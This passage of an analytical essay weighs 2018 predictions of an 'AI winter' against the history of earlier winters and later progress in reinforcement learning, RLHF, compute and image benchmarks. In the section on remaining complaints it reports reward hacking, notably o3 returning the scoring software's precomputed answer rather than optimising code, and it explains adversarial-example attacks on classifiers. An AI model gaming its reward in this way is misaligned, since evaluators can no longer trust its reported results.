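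The comparison is weakest where it treats deep learning's successes as narrow, like those of expert systems. In *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, the researcher Philippe Fournier-Viger (2018) observed that deep learning's recent breakthroughs were mostly in areas such as images and speech. He had seen so many computer vision products at a trade fair in China that year that he wondered what else the technique could do. Each trained network did have a narrow use, but the same training method had produced speech recognisers, translators and a Go champion, whereas every expert system needed its own rules, written and maintained by people. Deep learning avoided much of the cost that had ruined the expert systems business when data were plentiful, but Richbourg's warning about "tiny data" still applied when they were scarce.

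People were disappointed with AI in 2018 too, and not only in cars. MacWright reported that only 30% of the work of Facebook's assistant M had been automated and that contractors did the rest. TechTalks described other companies that had quietly hired people to do what their AI was supposed to do.

The last step is withdrawal. Haigh gives three reasons why funders could do so much damage by withdrawing in the 1970s: a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced nothing with enough commercial potential to attract other sponsors. By 2018, a few companies again dominated the most expensive research, and computing bills were rising fast. But AI now had products, so the analogy fails on the third reason, which Haigh thinks was perhaps the most important.

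### "Software 2.0" and the Fifth Generation

In May 2018, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's director of AI, gave a talk about "Software 2.0", the idea that engineers would increasingly train computers instead of programming them. That October, Piekniewski compared it to Japan's Fifth Generation computers, which "were supposed to program themselves" from a logical description of the task. He linked that project to the expert systems craze and was "pretty certain" that Software 2.0 would share its fate.

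The two ideas are similar in that a person specifies the result and leaves the computer to work out the procedure. The Japanese project used Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for an answer. Given a list of parents and their children, and a rule that a grandparent is a parent's parent, the computer can find all the grandparents without further instructions. With Software 2.0, the engineer supplies examples and a network, and training finds the weights.

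A Prolog programmer must be able to state the rules, and nobody can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian in a photograph. An engineer training a network needs only photographs in which someone has marked the pedestrians. Prolog also has to search through combinations of rules, which brings back the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described, while training adjusts all the network's weights a little at a time.

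A better objection came from Karpathy's own slides, which, as Piekniewski noted, showed that driving is full of odd cases that even people find hard to label. If two people disagree about whether a painted line marks a lane, the network has no correct answer to learn from, and someone has to write a rule after all. This limit on Software 2.0 is most serious for cars, where rare cases can kill, and much less serious for photo search.

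The history of the Fifth Generation project doesn't support the parallel very well either. A New York Times report from June 1992, which Thayer Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, says the project was ending after ten years and $400 million without meeting many of its goals. The newspaper blamed rapid change in the computer industry. The plan had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 it was at odds with the industry's direction, and Japan had kept to it anyway. Companies using neural networks in 2018 had made no ten-year commitment to a single design.

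Japan's government also kept funding the project for about five years after the Lisp machine market collapsed, and a successor programme was already starting. In Drew McDermott's worst case, the government would have left computing immediately. Public funders can be slow to react to disappointment, which weakens any prediction of a sudden collapse based on this project.

### "This time AI makes money"

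The most common reply to the historical argument was that AI had become profitable. MacWright quoted two well-known researchers who gave this reply. Richard Socher said there would be no winter because Google search, social media and now other businesses were using AI in production with great returns. Andrew Ng conceded there was hype but saw "a strong underlying driver of real value".

This is a good reason to expect AI to survive, but it doesn't rule out a crash, because AI also made money in the 1980s. DEC's $40 million a year did not save the companies that sold expert systems. Piekniewski's *AI winter addendum* (2018) argues that expected returns matter more than present revenue. Expert systems are the best historical example of this, although he did not use them there. The National Research Council judged that expert systems represented "a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure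 of technology".

Still, one difference between the two kinds of revenue favours Socher and Ng. Every buyer of an expert system had to pay for its own specialists, so DEC's success was hard to copy. Google could employ one team to improve a search engine and spread the cost over a billion users. It could also measure whether a new network increased advertising income and keep the network if it did, whatever happened to self-driving cars. Piekniewski's argument is therefore stronger against venture funds than against Google.

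Others replied that large companies had replaced governments as the main funders. In 2020 the events company RE•WORK asked AI specialists whether they expected another winter. Aditya Grover of Facebook's AI laboratory pointed to the big corporate laboratories, which published papers and released data and code. Jane Wang of DeepMind thought AI was already too widespread and useful for a winter like the earlier ones. Most of the others agreed, though nearly all of them earned their living from AI.

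Alireza Fathi of Google Research gave the most uneasy answer, saying that self-driving cars had not turned out as people expected and that new graduates were finding it much harder to get AI jobs at some large companies. But Fathi also saw AI in almost every major product, and concluded that specialists might become less special because there were enough of them. Kavita Ganesan, a consultant, cited a Gartner survey in which 66% of organisations had increased their AI investment or left it unchanged since the pandemic began. That figure offers limited reassurance because it counts increased and unchanged investment together and leaves a third of organisations unaccounted for.

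Corporate funding can also be withdrawn. IBM helped start AI research in the 1950s, then turned against broad support for it in an internal report around 1960. Exxon owned a speech recognition business in the early 1980s and left the field within a few years. MacWright thought the concentration of funding in 2018 was similar to that of the government era, because a few people changing their minds could still sink the industry. He may have underestimated how hard it would be for companies to give up technology their main products already used. They could much more easily close a laboratory doing long-range research, as they had done before.

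Grover also counted openness as an advantage. Open papers would make a winter less destructive and the recovery quicker, but they give investors no particular reason to keep funding the field. If a company closes its laboratory, researchers elsewhere can continue from its published code. Speech recognition research survived a funding cut in a similar way, even without the internet. James and Janet Baker, who had worked in DARPA's programme as graduate students, took their statistical methods to IBM in 1975. IBM kept working on speech recognition after DARPA stopped paying for it, and the Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which released a successful dictation program in 1997.

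### How much two cases can show

A base rate is the frequency of an event in past cases, and forecasters often start from one before considering what is special about the present. The base rate for AI winters depends heavily on how many past winters people count. The table divides the number of winters by the 62 years from AI's founding workshop in 1956 to 2018 to get a yearly chance *p*, then calculates the chance of at least one new winter within five years as 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The last row instead assumes one crash per decade.

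| Count | Yearly chance | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One winter (Haigh) | 1.6% | 8% |
| Two winters (the usual histories) | 3.2% | 15% |
| Four winters (MacWright: 1966, 1969, 1974, 1987) | 6.5% | 28% |
| One per decade (Mind Matters) | 10% | 41% |

The answer varies fivefold before anyone considers deep learning itself. The formula also treats every year alike, whereas the forecasters believed that winters follow booms. On their view, the right comparison is with earlier booms, and by the usual count there were two, both of which ended in winters. Two cases are weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time. The cases were not independent either, because DARPA was a leading funder in both. The pattern could differ between countries. Haigh notes that in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early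 1990s.

The two earlier winters showed that another was possible, even for a technology with paying customers, but not that it was imminent. If every boom ends, the first two still differed too much in length for anyone to predict when a third would end. On the usual chronology, the first lasted about 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, and the second about seven, from 1980 to 1987. A third boom that began in 2012 and lasted between seven and 18 years would end between 2019 and 2030.

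### Weak results as the cause

In 2023, Erich Grunewald argued that both earlier winters happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, which left wild expectations unmet. Grunewald thought that if the results had been good, substantial investment would have continued even through a recession and cuts to academic funding. This explanation gives little support to the idea that AI winters come in cycles.

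The best support for this is Haigh's comparison of expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that some doubted were practical, led to impressive prototypes, and reached the market through startups with close ties to universities, at about the same time and in the same economy. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. If investors had simply been tired of ambitious software, databases should have suffered too. The more likely explanation is that customers needed many specialists to use expert systems but not to use databases.

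Other parts of the record fit less well. HARPY came close to its targets, but DARPA still ended the programme. Lisp machines worked but lost out to cheaper computers. Politics and budgets explain some of the American cuts, and an argument about one laboratory explains some of the British ones. Weak results probably made AI easy to cut but did not determine when the cuts came.

Expectations still matter in Grunewald's account, because results have to impress the people paying. The account therefore doesn't fully refute Piekniewski's. But if better results can catch up with expectations, a forecaster in 2018 could not learn much from what happened in 1974 and 1987. The forecast depended on whether deep learning would keep improving in ways that customers would pay for.

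## Evidence from reinforcement learning experiments

The boom's most famous result, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, came from reinforcement learning, but by early 2018 many people who worked with the method were frustrated because it was slow and unreliable, and almost nobody had found a commercial use for it. These problems mattered to the forecasts because much of the hope for general-purpose AI rested on reinforcement learning. In principle, a system that learns from reward alone could learn any task. Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google Brain, said this kind of dream "fuels billions of dollars of funding".

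### Irpan's complaints

In February 2018, Irpan described the field's problems in a blog post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

Irpan's first complaint was about sample efficiency. The usual test was a set of 57 Atari video games. The best system he knew of, DeepMind's Rainbow DQN, needed about 18 million frames of each game before its median score matched a human's. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. In another DeepMind project, simulated bodies needed 6,400 hours of processor time, by his estimate, to learn to run over obstacles.

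These systems needed far more data than a human player but less than earlier systems. The previous record was 70 million frames, and DeepMind's original Atari system of 2015 had not reached the human level after 200 million frames. The data needed had fallen by a factor of more than ten in about two years, so reinforcement learning was inefficient in 2018 but had not stalled.

Irpan also pointed out that other methods often worked better. In 2012, researchers had controlled similar simulated robots in nearly real time, without any training, by having a planning program try out actions in the physics simulator. He admitted the comparison was unfair, because the planner could consult the simulator and the learning system couldn't, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the robot to walk.

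Rewards were also difficult to design. A sparse reward arrives only when the system reaches the goal, which may never happen by accident. A shaped reward also gives points for partial progress, which makes learning easier, but the system may find a way to collect the points without doing the task. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's system could earn more points by gathering power-ups than by finishing the race. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to pick up a red Lego block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Salesforce trained a program to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of similarity to summaries written by people. The program got the highest score but produced broken fragments of sentences, so Salesforce chose a different model.

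Even with a good reward, training could settle on a poor solution. A simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earns reward for moving forward. In one run it fell over early on and ended up sliding on its back. Irpan guessed that by then it was easier to get faster at sliding than to learn to stand up and run.

Irpan was most annoyed by the role of chance. A number called the seed determines the random weights and actions that training starts from. Irpan ran the same program with ten different seeds on one of the easiest standard tasks, balancing a pendulum. Seven runs worked and three failed, which counted as a success by the field's standards. When a run fails, the researcher can't easily tell whether the cause is a bug, a bad setting or bad luck. Irpan quoted Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that ordinary training on labelled examples "wants to work" but reinforcement learning "must be forced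 to work". Karpathy had needed about six weeks to get a basic algorithm to work half the time.

None of this led Irpan to forecast a winter. He was criticising current methods, and wrote that he wanted more research and more people in the field. He saw no reason why the technique couldn't work given more time, and planned to tell anyone curious about it to ask again in a few years. The futures he found plausible included training a network by some faster method first and using reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning, and learning the reward from human ratings instead of writing it by hand.

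His post does little to support a prediction of funding collapse. He looked for practical uses of deep reinforcement learning and could confirm only two, both at Google: saving electricity in data centres and designing image-recognition networks automatically. Because the technique had so few customers, it could not disappoint many of them. It could still disappoint investors who had put in money because of its promise, which is the danger Piekniewski had in mind.

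### How much depended on luck

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had tested the same problem more systematically than Irpan did with the pendulum. The team, from McGill University and the Microsoft laboratory Maluuba, trained four popular algorithms to control simulated robots, mainly HalfCheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper. They changed one thing at a time, such as the network size, reward scale, seed or code version, and usually ran each setup with five seeds.

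The best-known experiment, reported in "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different random seeds. It then compared the average of five runs with the average of the other five. A standard statistical test of the difference gave *p* = 0.0016. A difference that large should appear about once in 600 such comparisons when only chance separates the groups, as it did here. A researcher who had labelled one group "old method" and the other "new method" could have published the difference as an improvement.

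That *p*-value needs some caution, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look far more extreme than others. Irpan warned about what "careful selection" can produce. Henderson and colleagues noted that published papers did sometimes report only the best few of several runs, or average fewer than five. According to a follow-up study, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did the team's own paper.

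The choice of implementation affected results as much as the random seed did. Several groups had written their own versions of TRPO, which other researchers treated as the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three of them with the same main settings and got the scores below. Higher is better, and the figure after ± is the standard error over five runs.

| Version of TRPO | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
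|---|---|---|
| Original code (2015) | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| rllab (2016) | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

The OpenAI version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah, where its score was about a tenth of the original's. A researcher could therefore easily make a new algorithm outperform TRPO by choosing a weak version for the comparison. Network size had similarly large effects. Another algorithm, PPO, scored 2201 on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 neurons and −1180 with layers of 400 and 300.

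Unreliable evaluation remained a problem after the forecasts of 2018 and 2019. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that five runs per task were still far too few on a common set of Atari tests. When researchers compared only average scores, a change that just added random noise looked like an improvement about half the time. With proper statistics, several widely cited advances disappeared or turned into losses.

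These experiments show that many small advances in the literature may have been luck, but this doubt doesn't extend to the large ones, because no choice of random seed lets a weak program beat a Go champion. The experiments also made it hard to argue from published averages in 2018 that the field was racing ahead or that it had stopped.

### Three results in the forecasters' case

Piekniewski drew on three well-known reinforcement learning projects in his updates, but wrote that he couldn't care less about games. He thought the only AI problem worth solving was Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are among the hardest to build into machines. Success in a game would therefore have done little to change his mind, although he was willing to report failures.

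He called *Montezuma's Revenge* unsolved shortly before learning that it had been solved. In this Atari game, an explorer must climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything, so rewards are very sparse. If reaching the first reward took 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random play would succeed about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. The system has nothing to learn from until it succeeds once.

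OpenAI addressed this problem by adding a reward for curiosity. Its program earned points for reaching situations it could not yet predict, so it kept exploring even when the game's own score stayed at zero. The result pleased Piekniewski because it depended on prediction, the subject of his research. In January he added that Uber's AI laboratory had also solved the game, a few weeks after OpenAI, and wrote that this settled the matter.

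Irpan had discussed curiosity rewards in February. Many such ideas dated from the 1980s or earlier, and he knew of none that worked consistently in every environment. The solution to one game didn't refute that, but it showed that researchers could overcome a famous failure within months using an idea they already had. Any list of unsolved problems is therefore poor evidence for a technical wall.

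*Dota 2* is a much more complicated game, in which two teams of five players fight over a map they can only partly see. In early 2018, OpenAI's program could play only a simplified version with one character on each side. By that summer OpenAI had a full team, OpenAI Five, which beat human players under restricted rules that, as Piekniewski noted, favoured the computer in many ways. In August it lost to professionals with most of those restrictions lifted. Piekniewski found the defeat hilarious, given how much OpenAI had spent on training.

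OpenAI Five's earlier defeat came less than two months into a ten-month training run. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its record as 7,215 wins in 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

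OpenAI Five could still play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and the rules barred both sides from using a few items that let a player control several units at once. Engineers had scripted some of the program's decisions, such as what order to buy equipment in. The program also received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. Berner and colleagues argued that this gave it no significant advantage, though a human has to click around the map to see everything the program received at once.

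The main change since August was the amount of training. OpenAI used PPO, one of the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues had found sensitive to small changes, and ran it on up to 1,536 graphics processors at a time. Training took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² floating-point operations. The system processed roughly a million frames of play every second for 180 days, equivalent to well over ten thousand years of *Dota 2*.

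The match was a success for reinforcement learning, but it also confirmed Irpan's complaint about sample efficiency. It fitted his list of conditions that make the method work. The game provided nearly unlimited experience, the program could play against itself, and the reward was rich, with points for things like gathering resources and killing opponents as well as for winning. Few tasks outside games had all of these features. A company training a warehouse robot, for example, could not give it ten thousand years of practice.

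OpenAI tried to get around that limit with a robot hand it presented in October 2019. Researchers trained a network in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with one hand, then transferred it to a real robot. Piekniewski called the project a train wreck. The robot succeeded only 20% of the time after training that he estimated at the equivalent of 12,000 years. It also depended on a cube that sent its position over Bluetooth, and a conventional "symbolic" program, not the network, computed the solution to the puzzle.

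The last objection was a fair criticism of the publicity, because many people would take "solving a Rubik's Cube" to mean solving the puzzle. The symbolic solver worked out which face to turn next, and the network moved the fingers to turn it. But ordinary software had been solving the puzzle for decades, and the difficult part was handling the cube without dropping it. Piekniewski himself considered problems of this kind worth solving.

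The 20% figure applied to the hardest scrambles, and OpenAI gave 60% for easier ones. Even the 20% rate suggests the hand had learned a good deal, though it was still too unreliable for factory work. Undoing the worst possible scramble takes 26 quarter turns, so if each turn is independent and equally likely to succeed, 20% overall corresponds to about 94% per turn (0.94²⁶ ≈ 0.20).

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) criticised OpenAI's paper for a different reason. He thought it read like a year spent finding the right ways to vary the simulation for one puzzle, with no general lesson for robotics. OpenAI had varied the simulation at random to prepare the network for the real world, a technique called domain randomisation. If the simulated cube is sometimes heavier or more slippery than the real one, the network can't rely on any single weight or texture. But engineers had to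 decide which properties to vary and program each one. Irpan (2024) observed that robot learning had since drifted towards imitating human demonstrations, which was easier and made better use of computing power.

### Learning a reward from human preferences

Chen Tessler of the Technion, an Israeli university, replied to Irpan's original post two years later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*. Tessler argued that researchers had tackled most of Irpan's problems, with methods that needed less data, learned from human preferences or worked in unfamiliar surroundings. Irpan was less positive in August 2020, judging that deep reinforcement learning had improved "a little faster" than he expected, while learning from unlabelled data had improved "way faster".

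Large language models are first trained to predict text, which requires no labels. This stage, called pretraining, gives the network a great deal of knowledge but does not specifically train it to answer questions helpfully, since a question on the internet may be followed by another question or an insult. Companies therefore added further stages of training.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes next and deals with the problem that nobody can write a formula for a good answer. It works like this:

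1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

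The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of human judgement. Training therefore maximises the average of

*r* − *β* · log(*π* / *π*₀)

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, *π*₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become far more likely than it used to be, it must earn a much higher score to be worth it. This keeps the model close to ordinary language while its behaviour changes. Salesforce's summariser, with its broken sentences, shows what can happen when the score matters too much.

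In 2018, Irpan had already praised a 2017 paper in which a reward learned from human ratings trained a system better than the original handwritten reward. Both reinforcement learning and plain supervised fine-tuning contributed to the chatbots that followed. Irpan stressed how well the fine-tuning had worked. It let a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperform an untuned one with 175 billion, and he thought this finding was basically what had made ChatGPT possible.

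Irpan had long told critics that reinforcement learning from scratch was "insane" but useful for comparing algorithms, and that in the long run people would apply reinforcement learning to models trained in other ways. By January 2024 people were doing this, as he had wanted, but he was unhappy about it. Specialists in RLHF told him that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm gave decent results if the preference data were good. Years of work on better algorithms seemed to matter less than the model and the data.

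Irpan recalled a slide Yann LeCun had shown in 2016, which compared learning without labels to a cake, learning from labels to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. He thought this had come "slightly true".

### Reward for correct answers

The role of reinforcement learning soon grew. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to spend more time on a long internal "chain of thought" before answering (Irpan, 2024, *late o1 thoughts*). The extra reasoning was meant to help most in mathematics, coding and research. Mathematics and coding also have the advantage that a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

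Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes the methods as more or less related to RLHF, but the reward comes from a check instead of a model of human taste. In a common version, the language model writes a group of attempts at one problem. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attempt is then judged against the group:

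advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. Over thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a calculation, become more common.

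The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the clearest before-and-after measurement in its January 2025 paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. During training, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The network stayed the same size, so the increase came from the additional training.

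By the end of 2025, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards was standard. Karpathy, who had once complained that reinforcement learning must be forced to work, called it the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison 2025). He said the models develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, without being taught them directly. Models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use a great deal of RLHF, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

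Interconnects' *an unexpected rl renaissance* raises the question of why researchers had overlooked a reinforcement learning recipe that, once known, turned out to work on older language models too. If its components were available earlier, part of the apparent stall was a failure to combine them. An outsider counting failures in 2018 could not have seen that, and most insiders didn't either.

### Why pretraining made the difference

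Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 16 succeeds on 56% of such problems, and the model can learn from those. If the chance is 0.01%, the figure falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or a working program, because it produces meaningless strings of characters. DeepSeek's pretrained model solved 15.6% of its test problems before reinforcement learning began, an advantage that Atari systems trained from scratch did not have.

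*Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, an article in The Gradient, argued that most reinforcement learning started without the prior knowledge people bring to a new task. It compared this to learning a board game when you have never played any game, and a friend tells you which moves are legal but not what they mean or how to score. You would lose thousands of times before barely winning. A person who picks up an Atari game in minutes already knows what ladders and keys are for, and can guess that falling off a cliff is bad.

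On this view, Irpan's comparison between 83 hours and a few minutes was partly a comparison between a newborn and an adult. Pretraining supplies something like the adult's background knowledge. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, but companies can pretrain it once and then use it for thousands of tasks, whereas an Atari system had to start again with each game. Pretraining therefore increased the total amount of data needed but reduced the amount needed to learn each additional task.

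AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves before it was trained with reinforcement learning, and in 2018 Irpan pointed to it as a model for the future. The expert games covered only Go, however, and using the same approach more broadly required a much wider collection of examples, which text from the internet later provided.

The change affected Irpan's expectations for AI as a whole. He defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can match people at almost all economically valuable work. In 2015 he had given it a 10% chance of arriving by 2045. In 2020 he moved that date to 2035, and in 2024 he moved it to 2028. He explained in 2020 that one of his mistakes was underestimating how fast research tools improve. He wrote that tools always feel inadequate to their users, so their current state is a bad basis for predicting how long something will take. Irpan had written the best-known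 complaint about reinforcement learning, but he thus rejected the kind of inference needed to predict a winter from it.

### Which complaints remain

Exploration is still inefficient on hard problems. One newer method, POPE, gives a model part of a known solution when it can't solve a problem unaided, and trains it to continue from there. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that this raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 49.6% with standard reinforcement learning to 53.1%, and on another competition from 31.0% to 37.8%. These figures compare two training methods and are not a good measure of the best available models. The gains show that standard training failed to teach the model some problems it could have learned to solve. But POPE takes its hints from existing solutions, so it only works on problems that somebody has already solved.

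Reward exploitation also persists, and more capable systems can exploit a reward in cleverer ways. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring software had already computed. As with the Lego block, the reward measured something close to what the researchers wanted, and training had favoured whatever raised it. A human reading the code can catch such a trick, but Irpan noted in 2020 that checking rewards by hand requires the labour that automatic rewards were supposed to save.

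Reinforcement learning also still works best where Irpan said it would. In 2024 he listed the conditions under which learning through self-play had worked at OpenAI: a small, game-like world, a reward that reflected the truth and was neither too easy nor too hard to earn, and the ability to restart quickly and run faster than real time. Elsewhere it had "sputtered and died". Mathematics and programming nearly meet these conditions, since a model can attempt a problem thousands of times an hour and a wrong answer does no harm. Medical treatment and company strategy don't, because their results take months or years to appear and nobody can rerun the same case.

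## Evidence from image benchmarks and computing power

Piekniewski argued, under the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale", that extra computing power had stopped improving image classifiers by 2018. Deep learning first became known for image recognition and worked best there, so such a stall would have been stronger evidence of a technical limit than any failure in reinforcement learning. Piekniewski's main evidence was a chart that OpenAI had published twelve days earlier to make nearly the opposite point.

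### OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates how much computing it took to train well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.

OpenAI made the estimates in two ways. If a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, usually assuming the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough when the largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of 300,000.

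The table shows some of the estimates. The figure for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without studying human games, comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Photographs | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG (2014) | Photographs | 0.098 | 17 |
| ResNet (2015) | Photographs | 0.117 | 20 |
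| Xception (2016) | Photographs | 5 | 860 |
| Google's translation system (2016) | Translation | 79 | 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 1,860 | 320,000 |

OpenAI originally wrote, in wording quoted by AI Impacts, that the trend in computing power used for the largest training runs was a doubling every 3.5 months. It later changed the figure to 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, computing power would have grown only sevenfold over the same period. Better chips explained part of the difference, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

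An addendum extended the data back to 1959. Training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, and the two AI winters had little visible effect on this trend. The addendum covers only systems that learn, so it leaves out the expert systems that received much of the funding in the 1980s. Even so, it suggests that training compute is a poor measure of funding for AI as a whole.

### "Deep learning (does not) scale"

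Piekniewski read the chart as showing that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet was not 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times. In his reading, VGG and ResNet had levelled off at about ten times AlexNet's compute, Xception was only slightly better, and by about 100 times the designs for image classification were "pretty much saturated". The systems further up the chart translated text or played games.

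His figure of 100 is probably about right, although OpenAI's estimate for Xception is higher. OpenAI assumed 30 days of training, but François Chollet, who designed Xception, reported a run of that length only on a huge private collection of Google's photographs. Chollet's ImageNet run took about three days on the same number of chips, which works out at nearly 90 times AlexNet's compute.

Piekniewski offered two reasons for the levelling off. One was that extra compute doesn't help much without far more data, which he thought only simulated games could supply in practice. But Facebook had already found another source. On 2 May 2018, it had announced a network first trained on a billion public Instagram photographs, with people's hashtags as rough labels. After further training on ImageNet, the network's first guess was right for 85.4% of the test photographs, a record. This measure, called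 top-1 accuracy, is stricter than the one used in AlexNet's contest, which allowed five guesses. Facebook needed about 800 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, so Piekniewski was right that data and compute have to grow together, but the pictures already existed and nobody had to pay for labels.

His other reason was that simply enlarging AlexNet didn't work, so researchers had to "fiddle with specific architectures". This was also true, but the fiddling produced much more efficient networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. For a company with a fixed budget, a design that needs a tenth of the compute is as useful as a computer that is ten times faster.

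### Classifiers that failed on new pictures

A classifier with a high benchmark score may do worse on pictures outside the benchmark. In June 2018, Piekniewski listed several new papers about this, starting with *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018).

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. For years, researchers had chosen between designs by their scores on the same 10,000 test pictures. Some designs might have won because they happened to suit those pictures, not because they were better at recognising pictures in general. Recht and colleagues therefore made a new test set of about 2,000 pictures from the same source, following the original selection procedure as closely as they could, and tried a broad range of existing networks on it.

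Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. Standard networks such as VGG and ResNet went from about 93% to about 85%, so they made roughly twice as many mistakes.

Piekniewski presented this as a case of "data snooping", in which researchers reuse test data until the scores are biased. But Recht and colleagues had argued that this was probably not the cause. If it had been, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had had the most chances to adapt to the old test. The newer, more accurate networks lost the least and still did best overall. The likelier explanation was that small differences between the new and old pictures, which people would hardly notice, had lowered the networks' accuracy.

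The same group then repeated the experiment with ImageNet. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, equivalent to about five years of progress. But each point that a newer network had gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. The networks were therefore less accurate than the old test had indicated but were improving faster, which makes the retests poor evidence of a stall.

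Other papers on Piekniewski's list were about adversarial examples, altered pictures like the panda that a network took for a gibbon. The usual method borrows the mathematics of training. Backpropagation can work out how the error *L* depends on each pixel of a picture *x*, just as it does for each weight. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the error larger:

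*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

If *ε* is small enough, a person sees no difference. Researchers also fooled networks with even simpler attacks, such as rotating a picture slightly, shifting it or changing its hue. In one study, changing a single pixel fooled networks on about two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 pictures tested, but on only about one in six of the much larger ImageNet photographs.

Piekniewski concluded from these results that the field was "stuck in a wrong paradigm" and not even moving in the right direction. Newer networks held up better in the retests, which contradicts his claim about direction. He had a stronger case that the weakness was deep, and researchers found no general cure for adversarial examples in the following years. This brittleness, like the problem of hard-to-label road scenes, matters far more for self-driving cars than for photo search. The brittleness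 papers were therefore good evidence that some products, especially self-driving cars, would be late, but weak evidence that more compute had stopped helping.

### Ten thousand times the compute

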